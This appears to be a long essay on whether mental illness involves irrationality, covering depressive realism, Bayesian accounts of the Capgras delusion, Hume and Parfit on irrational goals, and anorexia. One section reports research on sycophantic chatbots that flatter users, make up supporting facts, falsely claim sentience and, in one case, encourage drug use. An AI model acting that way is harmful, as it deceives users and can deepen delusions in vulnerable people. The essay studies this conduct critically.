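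Other researchers have questioned whether the healthy students were wrong. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains that Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the light came on often and there were long gaps between rounds. During a gap nobody presses and the light stays off. Suppose a student presses in 20 rounds and not in another 20, and the light comes on 15 times in each set. Her control is zero. But if she also counts 40 gaps as times when she did not press, the light came on in only 15 of those 60 cases, or 25%, and her control appears to be 75% − 25% = 50%. Counted this way, the healthy students were correct and the depressed ones had ignored part of the evidence.

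Passivity may also matter, according to *Illusions of causality*, because people who act less often see fewer coincidences that could fool them. In a 40-round game where the light comes on three quarters of the time whether or not the player presses, someone who presses in 32 rounds will see it follow her press 24 times, while someone who presses in eight will see this only six times.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and asked them to estimate their control throughout the game as well as at the end. Depressive symptoms were not associated with greater accuracy in either group. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, which contradicts the original result. Alloy told Jordan News (*Sadder but wiser?*) that the new study was not a direct replication because it repeated only the second of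 her four experiments, which had the least robust findings, and measured symptoms before the day of the test, when participants' moods might have been different. She also objected that the healthy participants had shown no illusion of control, so there was no error for depressed people to avoid. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but if healthy people do not reliably have the illusion, depressed people can hardly have a reliable advantage in lacking it.

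Pooled results are similar. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found that depressed people had an advantage in accuracy of only 0.07 of a standard deviation, and that both they and non-depressed people were too optimistic on average. The newest meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), covers 33,043 people and finds a slight disadvantage of 0.09. Depressed people were more likely to be realistic when they judged their own control or faced complex problems. Lingnan University's *A depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* reports that people in a low mood were better at working out who was lying in videos but worse at reading other people's emotions. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, so the advantage is weakest in the people whose depression counts as a serious mental illness.

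A study of everyday predictions also provides evidence against the idea. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports that Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues asked 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms to estimate the chance that each of 40 common events, such as getting a headache or receiving a gift, would happen to them in the coming month. Participants later reported which events had happened. People with few symptoms expected too many good events, and people with many symptoms expected too few. The depressed participants readily raised their estimates after something good happened, but by the third month they had often lowered them again. The study relied on participants' own reports, so if depressed people also forget good events, their expectations were even further below reality than the study measured.

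There is better support for the narrower claim that some patients lack particular biases common in healthy people. When healthy people learn how likely various misfortunes are, they revise their expectations more after good news than after bad. Depressed people revise them by similar amounts in both directions, and an independent replication has confirmed this difference between the groups for negative events. Most people also become more willing to gamble when it could spare them a certain loss, even if the gamble is no better on average. Brown and colleagues found in 2013 that patients with schizophrenia did not show this shift, but the patients could simply have cared less about losing rather than reasoned better.

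## Correct inference from a wrong model of the world

Maher's defence of the Capgras patient depends on how strong a strange experience would have to be to outweigh everything else the man knows. Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate this. For two rival hypotheses, it says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable the first hypothesis is than the second before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

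Suppose a man puts the chance that an impostor has replaced his wife at 1 in 100,000. After a brain injury, she no longer feels familiar to him, which is 990 times more likely if she is an impostor than if she is his wife. This raises the odds of an impostor from 1:99,999 to 990:99,999, a probability of about 1%, so he should still be about 99% sure that the woman is his wife.

The table gives the result of the same evidence for other priors.

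| Prior probability of an impostor | Probability after the missing feeling |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

With this evidence, the delusion is more likely to be true than false only if the person's prior was above 1 in 991. A defender of Maher therefore has to assume either that the husband was already unusually suspicious or that his evidence was much stronger.

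### The dispute over the prior

Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2010), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, argued that the first step of the delusion is rational. They gave the impostor hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 100 and a likelihood ratio of 999, which makes the odds about 10 to 1 that the woman is a stranger. The patient has made no mistake so far if these numbers are right. They also thought that the whole inference is unconscious. People are not aware of their own bodily response to a face, so the first thing the patient notices is the conviction that this is not his wife. Young (2011) replied in *On abductive inference and delusional belief* that conscious experience still helps explain the delusion. The disagreement matters for rationality because, if the patient cannot inspect the process that gave him the belief, its agreement with Bayes' rule does not show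 that he weighed anything himself.

The account also has to explain why people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, who lack the same bodily response, are not deluded. Coltheart and colleagues suggested that these people at first believe they are facing a stranger, but correct themselves when they consider other evidence. For example, a man's friends vouch for the woman, her ring has his wife's initials in it, and she remembers things that only his wife could know. In one of their illustrations, a man starts out 99% sure that the woman is a stranger, and he thinks there is a 1% chance of seeing such evidence if she is a stranger and a 90% chance if she is his wife. Bayes' rule then cuts his confidence to 52%, and a second, independent piece of equally good evidence would cut it to about 1%.

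The Capgras patient does not make this correction. He disregards what his friends tell him, or invents differences between the woman and his wife to explain it away. Coltheart and colleagues treat this failure as the second factor in the two-factor theory, and as the point at which he stops being rational.

Ryan McKay, in *Delusional Inference* (2012), objected that a prior of 1 in 100 is absurdly high. A man who held it and met his wife once a day would expect to find an impostor more than three times a year. Using a prior of 0.00027, or about one impostor every ten years, and leaving the other numbers unchanged, McKay calculated a 21% probability that the woman is a stranger, so the man should go on believing that she is his wife. Even this prior is too high, since hardly anybody has ever met a perfect double of his wife.

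Coltheart and colleagues could answer that the missing feeling is much stronger evidence than they assumed. But the feeling is still missing when friends argue against the delusion, so if it was strong enough to outweigh the woman's own word, it should outweigh theirs too, and the people with frontal damage should stay deluded. Coltheart and colleagues also admitted that they knew of no evidence that these people ever become deluded, even briefly.

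McKay's most serious objection concerns timing. If the patient lost the ability to take in new evidence before or when the feeling went missing, he could not have responded to its absence either. He would have to lose that ability after forming the delusion but before his family had time to argue with him. A man without it would also fail to notice a change of government or weather, and McKay knew of no deluded patients that rigid.

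Coltheart and colleagues had partly anticipated this by proposing that the ability is weakened, not destroyed. Everyone has odd thoughts, and a weakened ability is enough to dismiss a passing one, but the patient's response is missing every time he sees his wife. They cited a woman known as AR who, after a stroke, believed that her paralysed left arm belonged to her mother. When doctors ran ice water into her left ear, which stimulates the right side of the brain, she agreed that the arm was hers, but two hours later the delusion had returned. A weakened ability makes the timing less of a problem, since strong evidence could still change the belief, but it does not justify the prior.

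### Ignoring the prior

McKay proposed that the second fault is a bias towards whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, however improbable it was beforehand. In his model, the patient moves each prior a small part of the way towards even odds before applying Bayes' rule. If he moves it 2% of the way, a prior of 0.00027 becomes:

0.98 × 0.00027 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0103

The same evidence then gives a 91% probability that the person is a stranger. The two faults can arise in either order. People with frontal damage but no bias never become deluded.

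McKay's biased patient therefore ends up as confident as the flawless reasoner in Coltheart's example, because the bias has the same effect as starting with a prior of about 1%. Nobody could tell from a man's belief about his wife alone whether he had reasoned badly from a sensible prior or perfectly from a strange one. His other beliefs might reveal it, because a general bias should also lead him to accept other far-fetched explanations when they fit the evidence. Many Capgras patients have no other delusion, which is a difficulty for McKay unless ordinary life rarely presents anything as striking as a wife who feels like a stranger.

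The usual beads task cannot detect this bias because the two jars start out equally likely, so a player who ignores the prior gets the same answer as one who uses it. McKay suggested paying people to play a version in which one jar is more likely from the start.

He also suggested a cause for the bias, based on a theory called predictive processing. *Delusional predictions and explanations* (Parrott, 2019) explains that, on this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and produces an error signal when a prediction fails. New beliefs then serve to explain the unexpected input. If the signal is too strong, a small surprise may seem to need a large explanation. McKay cites a 2007 brain-imaging study in which people learned which foods caused allergic reactions. In healthy participants, an area of the right prefrontal cortex responded more to outcomes that broke the learned pattern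 than to those that fitted it. In patients with delusions, it responded about equally to both, and the difference was smallest in those with the most severe delusions. This suggests that patients register surprise abnormally even on neutral topics. It is only indirect evidence for McKay's bias, because no participant had to choose between a probable and an improbable explanation.

### Behaviour that is optimal under some belief

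The complete class theorem in statistics makes the ambiguity between a bad inference and a strange prior much more general. Abraham Wald proved early versions of it in the 1940s. The theorem concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. Under certain technical conditions, any rule that no other rule dominates is the best one for somebody with a particular prior, or comes as close as one likes to being the best.

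For example, a man gains 1 unit of satisfaction when he opens his door to a neighbour, loses 99 when he opens it to an attacker, and gains or loses nothing when he leaves it shut. Opening it is worthwhile only if he thinks that fewer than one caller in a hundred is an attacker. An ideal reasoner who thought attackers were more common than that would never open the door. Neither would one who thought that only one caller in 500 was an attacker but would lose 1,000 units in an attack. If the man never opens his door, an observer can't tell from that alone whether he has an unusual belief about the chance of an attack or an unusual fear of one.

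Some conduct remains irrational under the theorem. Suppose the man pays for a door camera, studies the picture, and keeps the door shut whatever he sees. He would have been better off without the camera whether the caller was a neighbour or an attacker, so no belief about callers makes his conduct the best choice. An observer can explain it by assuming he enjoys watching the screen, but that changes the wants attributed to him, not just the beliefs.

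Researchers who apply the theorem to psychiatry often state it more broadly. In *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, Chamberlin (2023) says it suggests that any behaviour is optimal under some prior belief. When the behaviour is harmful, the result is "Bayes optimal pathology". A therapist can then ask what a client would have to believe for a symptom to make sense. Chamberlin reports that in some samples, more than half of the clients stopped having the symptom as soon as they had clearly put such a belief into words. This does not prove that the belief caused the symptom, because a client may also feel better after being offered a convincing story.

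In severe depression, a person's prior can be so strong that evidence barely changes their mind, even if they update correctly. Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, discuss a patient of the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin who wrote that she had failed so badly that she would bring her husband and children to hell. They imagine her receiving a present, which should count a little against the belief that she is a bad person. If she is 99.9% sure of that belief and thinks presents are twice as likely to go to good people, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence only to 99.8%, so to an outsider she seems to have ignored the present.

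### Waiting for a better offer

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues applied this idea to mental illness in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (2015). They distinguish faulty inference from a faulty model of the world. They argue that many patients may be reasoning correctly from a bad model, so psychiatrists should find out what the model contains.

They illustrate this with a game in which a player receives a small offer, between 9 and 35 pence, and decides in each round whether to take it or wait. If she waits, she may get an offer of 80 pence in its place, lose it and win nothing, or keep it for the next round. A game lasts four or eight rounds. The longer she waits, the less likely the high offer becomes and the more likely she is to lose the low one.

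The best choice depends on what the player thinks the odds are. Suppose she holds an offer of 30 pence and can wait one more round. If she believes she has a 30% chance of getting the 80 pence offer and a 20% chance of losing everything, waiting is worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 39 pence, so she should wait. If she believes the chances are 10% and 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 17 pence, so she should take the 30. Each choice is right given the belief behind it, though at most one of the beliefs is accurate.

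In an earlier brain-scanning experiment with this game, the researchers used each player's choices to estimate how quickly she thought the risk of losing the offer grew. They also estimated what they call precision, which is roughly her confidence that her chosen plan will succeed. Players with higher precision took the low offer less often and waited longer.

For the 2015 paper, the researchers simulated 256 games at each of several settings. Simulated players with low precision took the low offer early and behaved less consistently from game to game, which the researchers compare to impulsiveness. Players who underestimated the risk of losing the offer waited too long. The researchers proposed that people with addictions both have low precision and underestimate the risk. Like the addict in Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, such a person does the best he can given his beliefs,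 but unlike that addict, he has wrong beliefs about the world.

No one with an addiction took part in these simulations. They show that a flawless reasoner with particular beliefs would behave somewhat as addicts do, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues said they were still testing whether addicts have those beliefs. Low precision is also an odd kind of belief, because the researchers describe a player who has it as unable to postpone her response. That sounds more like the loss of control that many people would call the illness itself than like a mistaken opinion about the game.

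### Whether the theory can be wrong

If every behaviour is optimal under some set of beliefs and wants, finding a set that makes a patient's behaviour optimal is no discovery. Moutoussis and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the addiction paper, call this problem "the embarrassment of Bayesian riches". They add that some behaviour undoubtedly comes from broken inference, and give drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. A researcher could invent priors under which a man with dementia is right to put his keys in the oven every night, but those priors would explain nothing about his condition.

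Schwartenbeck and colleagues aim to tell apart causes that produce similar behaviour. People with addictions and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder might both take a low offer early, the first group because they have little confidence in any plan and the second because they anxiously expect to lose the offer at any moment. In the simulations, low confidence also makes the timing more erratic. Recording only that both groups fall short of the best strategy would miss this difference, which could affect their treatment.

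We can learn something about people from fitting such models when the result could have come out otherwise, as in a pain study that Moutoussis and colleagues describe. Healthy volunteers rated painful stimuli. The experimenters then gave them an inert treatment and secretly switched to harmless stimuli, so that the treatment seemed to work, and finally brought the painful stimuli back. Some volunteers went on reporting relief. A model that combined past ratings with current sensation best fitted the people who did not respond to the placebo, while a model that left out current sensation fitted better for those who did.

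This reply supports the method as a research tool, but not the claim that patients are rational. The theorem guarantees only that some priors will fit the choices a researcher has already seen. To show that a patient has those priors, the researcher would have to use them to predict the patient's choices in a different situation.

Even a successful prediction would not settle whether the patient is epistemically rational, because a prior is itself a belief. Bayes' rule determines how to update a probability on new evidence, but not which probability to start with. Philosophers who think any consistent prior is permissible would count a man with a 1% prior for impostors as rational. He still falls short of epistemic rationality, since before his injury he had overwhelming evidence that wives are almost never replaced by doubles. He fits Locke's description of arguing right from wrong principles,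 but someone who judged evidence properly would not have had those principles.

### Where the fault can lie

Huys and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, divide failures of decision-making into three classes: a person may frame the problem wrongly, use faulty mechanisms to solve it, or have learned from misleading experience. This scheme is more useful than classing a person's reasoning as either intact or broken, because only the use of faulty mechanisms is plainly a failure to reason.

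The Capgras calculation compares only two hypotheses, wife and impostor. A patient might also consider that an injury has changed how he responds to faces. That would explain the missing feeling equally well, so if he thought such an injury ten times as likely as an impostor beforehand, he should still think so afterwards. A patient who calculates perfectly can therefore go wrong because the true explanation never occurs to him. McKay's bias and a weakened ability to revise beliefs would be faults in the mechanisms.

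Misleading experience can produce a false belief even when nothing is wrong with the person. A child whose family constantly deceived her may reasonably conclude that people can't be trusted, and later distrust colleagues who mean her well. If she avoids them, she gets no evidence that could change her mind, much like the patients whose safety behaviours keep them from finding out that the street is safe. These classes are hard to separate in practice, because misleading experiences shape the priors a person later reasons from.

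### A user and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) formally models misleading experience in people who develop strange convictions during long conversations with AI chatbots. It begins with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Many commentators blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, which can arise in training because people often give good ratings to answers they agree with.

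In the model, a user starts at even odds between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In the simulations, vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two new facts. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the true claim and a 2 in 5 chance of favouring the false one.
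3. The chatbot mentions one fact. In an impartial reply it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply it reports whatever would most strengthen the view she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user revises her confidence by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues first considered a user who doesn't know that the chatbot might flatter her. She treats every reply as an honest report, so she takes each one to be 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim it favours is true as if it is false. One reply takes her from 50% to 60%, and a second in the same direction takes her to 69%. Replies in opposite directions cancel out. To pass 99%, she needs at least twelve more replies for a claim than against it, which multiply the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130.

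In this model, sycophantic replies reinforce each other because her confidence affects what she says next. If her first tentative remark happens to be that vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic reply makes her 60% sure of it. She is then more likely to say so again, and another sycophantic reply will strengthen her view. The chatbot would have confirmed that vaccines are safe just as readily if she had suggested that first.

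The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. The researchers cite an estimate that real chatbots give sycophantic answers 50% to 70% of the time. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's views, also misled her, but less often at every level. Some of the harm therefore comes from the agreement as well as the falsehoods.

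They then tried two remedies. One was a truthful chatbot, which can only choose which real facts to mention. This helped, but a chatbot that flattered users 10% of the time still misled them more than an impartial one did, because the two facts often point in different directions. If the user voices the false claim, the chatbot can support it unless both facts favour the truth, which happens 36% of the time. A truthful flatterer can therefore confirm her error in 64% of such rounds, while an impartial chatbot would do so in 40%.

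The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She did not know how often it was, so she estimated this from its replies while also estimating which claim was true. She went wrong much less often, but when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk fell because she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. When the two remedies were combined, the informed user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that made things up, probably because flattery is harder to notice when it consists of selected truths.

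### How rational the misled user is

The simulations support the limited claim that somebody can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still become almost certain of something false. The user who suspects nothing is "ideal" only in how she updates. She gives flattery a probability of zero, so no number of agreeable replies could make her consider it. A person who had heard that chatbots flatter people, or who merely knew that people flatter each other, would be epistemically irrational to rule it out completely.

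The informed user is a better model of a rational person. She has a correct account of how her evidence arises, and it follows mathematically that, if she starts at even odds, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the amounts of flattery she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues stress that a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is a good reason for companies to reduce flattery, but the small size of the increase also suggests that perfect reasoning with the right model protects most people quite well.

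The model does not show that rational people can become psychotic, because its user is sure of something false but her belief is not fixed, as a delusion is. If she turned to an impartial source whose reports favoured the truth 60% of the time on average, about 60 reports would lower her confidence from 99% to 50%. LT, by contrast, kept her belief when the man himself told her she was wrong. The user in the model also has no family or doctor to contradict her and no other source of news.

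Even starting odds make more sense for a question such as vaccine safety than for Torres's belief in a false universe. If the user began with a probability of 1 in 100,000, she would need 40 more confirmations than refutations to reach 99%. She would also hardly ever voice the idea, so the chatbot would nearly always confirm the opposite. Something else would first have to make the idea seem plausible, and in a psychotic illness that might be an abnormal experience. Chandra and colleagues say that they studied only how flattery affects belief, and that people in these cases often have other problems, such as spending far too long with the chatbot and withdrawing from friends.

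### Evidence from real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them found through a support group. The researchers used a language model to label the messages. On a sample of 560, its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

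So much flattery is consistent with the idea that it contributes to delusions, but the logs are not enough to establish this, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparable logs from people who received as much flattery and stayed well. The participants were also volunteers, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. Messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer conversations. This suggests that some users stayed for company, a motive missing from a model in which the user only wants to know whether a claim is true.

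The logs also fit poorly with the simulations' informed user, who becomes suspicious when most replies are flattering. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Other studies that Chandra's team cites found that some people who notice flattery become more sceptical, while others accept it and even like it. Someone who sees that a source tells her whatever she wants to hear, and still counts its agreement as evidence, is reasoning badly by any of the model's standards.

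Clinical evidence is sparse. Moore and colleagues mention one published case study and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. They prefer the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because it names a symptom, not a diagnosis. Case notes can record that a patient's delusions grew while he used a chatbot, but they cannot show whether he would have become ill without it or was already becoming ill when he started using it for hours a day.

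## Whether goals themselves can be irrational

People misled by a chatbot usually want ordinary things, such as company or the truth, but come to believe false things. The man who wants to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press has no false beliefs. If he is irrational, his goal must be irrational, but according to an old and influential argument, goals cannot be irrational.

### Hume on reason and desire

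The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that he could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. He thought he could equally choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or prefer what he knew to be his own lesser good.

Hume thought that reason discovers what is true or false. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but he held that desires and emotions represent nothing, so no truth can conflict with them. In his view, being angry is a state like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. He allowed that people loosely call a desire or emotion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, such as fear of a burglar who does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. Even then, he thought, only the belief is strictly unreasonable.

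Hume thought that moral judgement comes from feeling, so he could still find the man's preference for letting the world burn monstrous, but he could not say that the man had reasoned badly.

The inference from "a desire represents nothing" to "reason cannot fault it" is weak. Two intentions can clash even though neither describes the world, as when someone intends to spend the same evening in Paris and in Rome. If that clash is irrational, rationality can apply to states of mind that are neither true nor false. Goals might therefore be irrational, but this does not show that any are.

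Philosophers often credit Hume with the view that practical rationality is only a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, points out that on this view it may not always be rational to be moral. But Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, cites work by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and notes that Hume may not have held this view. Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard, among others, have read Hume as denying that there are any norms of practical reason.

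Much of Hume's text favours the sceptical reading. He did write that reason is the slave of the passions, which suggests that its job is to find means. But he blamed a bad choice of means on a false belief about causes, and he predicted that people will stop wanting a means once they see that it won't work, without saying that they ought to. A woman who goes on washing her hands although she knows that it is making her late is irrational on the instrumental theory, but not on the sceptical reading, because all her beliefs are true. Anyone who thinks that she is irrational has gone beyond Hume on this reading, and needs another argument for the claim that only the choice of means, and not the goal, can be irrational.

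### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The English philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a preference can be irrational even when nothing else about the person is. He imagined a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain that will come on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would still choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. He has no superstitions about the day.

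The argument has five steps.

1. The man's beliefs are true and well supported.
2. He takes effective means to what he wants, and at any given moment his preferences are consistent.
3. Pain on a Tuesday hurts him as much as pain on any other day, so the day gives him no reason to care less about it.
4. If nothing counts in favour of agony over mild pain, it is irrational to prefer the agony.
5. So his preference is irrational, although he breaks no norm of belief, coherence or choice of means.

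Hume would reject the fourth step. Someone who thinks rationality is only coherence could instead dispute the second, because the man's preferences are not consistent over time. Suppose he is due mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday he will pay a pound to swap it for agony on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he minds the agony, and will pay another pound to swap it back. He is then two pounds poorer and has the pain he started with. His plans reverse much like those of the woman who resolves to stay sober and then drinks, so he may already be irrational by the standard of coherence.

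In Parfit's original version, the man's earlier self arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the arrangement. The example can avoid this conflict if the man does not care about Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. The American philosopher Sharon Street considered both versions in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and the philosopher Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), sets out her case.

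Street called the consistent man Indy and imagined that some odd evolutionary history had given him a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but stays calm and detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might when touching hot coals. He doesn't dread the operation beforehand, struggle during it or regret it later. Street thought Indy very strange but not obviously mistaken. She holds more generally that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person values and what follows from those values. She therefore rejects the third step and says that the day does matter for Indy, since he consistently treats it as mattering.

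Chappell objected that Street had changed the example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His Tuesday pain is therefore a different experience, and choosing it is sensible for anybody who wants to suffer less. Chappell proposed a cleaner test, in which Indy chooses between two experiences that a machine can give him. One is intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe that it is Wednesday if he must believe that to suffer fully. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

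Chappell's test shows that Street's most sympathetic character is not the man Parfit's argument requires. It does not prove the fourth step, which Chappell bases on the intuition that the man is irrational. Street can agree that someone who chose the Tuesday suffering would baffle us and still ask what mistake he has made.

One answer is that Parfit's man draws an arbitrary distinction. Perhaps he needs a reason to discount pain on Tuesdays, just as a physicist who said that gravity is weaker on Tuesdays would need evidence. But evidence bears on whether a law of physics is true, and Hume argued that preferences are not true or false. People also have plenty of arbitrary preferences, such as for a lucky number or a particular mug, and nobody minds. Parfit's man seems different because he will end up in agony. This suggests that his preference is irrational because he harms himself for nothing,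 and one account of rationality starts from this idea.

### Harming oneself without an adequate reason

The philosopher Bernard Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver held that some desires are irrational because of what is wanted. On their account, it is irrational to want death, pain, disability, or loss of freedom or pleasure for oneself without an adequate reason. A reason is a belief that the action will avoid a harm or bring a benefit to someone, not necessarily the person acting. Staying in the path of a speeding truck to win a one-dollar bet is irrational, but jumping in front of it to save a child is not. Nobody needs a reason to pass up a benefit, so a person can rationally skip a funny film just because she doesn't feel like going.

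On Gert's account, Parfit's man is irrational because he chooses more pain and nobody gains. This explanation doesn't depend on his preference being arbitrary or inconsistent. Hume's man who ruins himself to spare a stranger some uneasiness has a reason, but a far too weak one. The man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger is irrational if he will die with everyone else, but might not be if he could watch from somewhere safe. Gert accepted the awkward conclusion that vandals who are sure of escaping are not irrational to hurt people for no reason. They may be blind to something important, like JoJo, the son of a cruel dictator in Susan Wolf's example, but Gert's account treats that as a question of morality, not rationality. Gert did think it irrational to hurt oneself merely to hurt an enemy, since the enemy's suffering benefits no one.

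Martyrs and ascetics are the natural test because they accept harms on the list. A soldier who dies to save his friends has an adequate reason. A martyr who believes that renouncing her faith would damn her or weaken the faith of others also has one, in her own view. Catherine of Siena, a fourteenth-century Italian saint, gave up eating in 1380 and starved to death. She too had a reason, because she believed that God had sent her an illness to cure her of gluttony.

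By that standard Hadfield had an even better reason for dying, since he expected to save mankind. If any belief can supply a reason, his aim was rational on Gert and Culver's account. If only a rational belief can, his aim can count as irrational because it rested on a delusion, but the delusion is already a failure of epistemic rationality. Catherine's case would then depend on whether her religious beliefs were rational, the kind of question Edwards wanted to keep out of diagnosis.

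An ascetic who expects no reward from God and simply values self-denial is harder to judge. She might say that self-mastery is a benefit because it gives her an ability most people lack. The question is then whether that ability is worth what she gives up for it. Gert granted that rational people rank harms differently. Some dying patients refuse life-prolonging treatment to avoid the pain, while others accept it. He did not want to call any action irrational that a competent person would regard as rational, so he accepted as adequate any reason that a competent patient thought adequate. His account therefore clearly implies that people who harm themselves for no reason act irrationally, but in the disputed cases much depends on who counts as competent.

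### Valuing thinness above life

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent anorexic", a woman whose attitudes are all consistent and who would rather starve to death than have a figure full enough to keep her alive. Street counted her among the coherent eccentrics, who in Street's view make no mistake. Psychiatrists have asked people who actually have anorexia nervosa what they think.

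People with anorexia eat very little, fear gaining weight and often see themselves as fat however thin they are. Their death rate is about five times that of people of the same age, according to *Addressing the false dichotomy between autonomy and preservation of life* (2025). Clinicians call the disorder egosyntonic because people with anorexia tend to endorse their symptoms, unlike a compulsive washer who thinks her washing is pointless and wants to stop.

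Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young women with anorexia about how they made decisions. Tarasenko-Struc reports in *The Thin End of the Wedge* that most patients in the team's 2003 and 2006 studies passed a standard interview of capacity to make treatment decisions. The interview tests whether patients understand the facts, see that the facts apply to them, reason about them and can state a choice. Yet some patients who passed seemed ready to risk death rather than gain weight. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which discusses experimental brain surgery for the illness, draws on this research when it warns that patients may come to value being thin more than life itself.

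Tan and her colleagues proposed that these patients have "pathological values", which come from the disorder and are not truly the person's own. Gadsby (2025) summarises their evidence in *Pathologizing Values*. Almost no one without the diagnosis values thinness so intensely. Patients did not value it this much before they fell ill, they stop doing so when they recover, and those who are more severely ill value it more.

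Former patients often describe their illness in this way too. For the largest of the interview studies, *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia or had recently had it. Only two had been under a formal order for compulsory treatment, but 15 described losing their freedom to choose in some way, for example because doctors threatened them with such an order. All 29 thought doctors should be able to treat a patient against her will to save her life. Many had resisted treatment and were later grateful for it. One said that without it "I would have just starved myself to death". Several argued that a patient's acceptance of death is usually a product of the illness and not her real or settled view.

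This agreement is striking because these women might have been expected to object, but the researchers recruited all of them through treatment centres and so missed women who had avoided services altogether. Gratitude also shows only that a person's values have changed. A woman who leaves a religious order may be glad that her parents delayed her vows, but her gladness does not prove that her earlier faith was an illness or that it was not her own.

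### Objections to pathological values

Gadsby compares the proposal to drapetomania, a mental illness that some doctors in the American South attributed to enslaved people who ran away. People with "drapetomania" also had a distinctive value, caring more about freedom than safety. The value and the diagnosis went together perfectly because the diagnosis meant wanting to escape. Similarly, anyone who valued thinness as intensely as people with anorexia do would lose weight as they do and receive the same diagnosis. Evans adds in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* that anorexia partly consists of such values, and that the label "pathological" comes from the psychiatric system whose authority is in dispute.

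Tan's evidence might survive this objection if some of it did not depend on the definition. If the wish to be thin faded whenever patients regained weight, without anyone trying to talk them out of it, that would suggest that starvation was sustaining the wish. Better food, by contrast, would not have stopped enslaved people from wanting to be free. But showing what caused a value would not show that it isn't the patient's own. Tarasenko-Struc points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder might lead someone to see the value of cleanliness, and she may hold that value sensibly.

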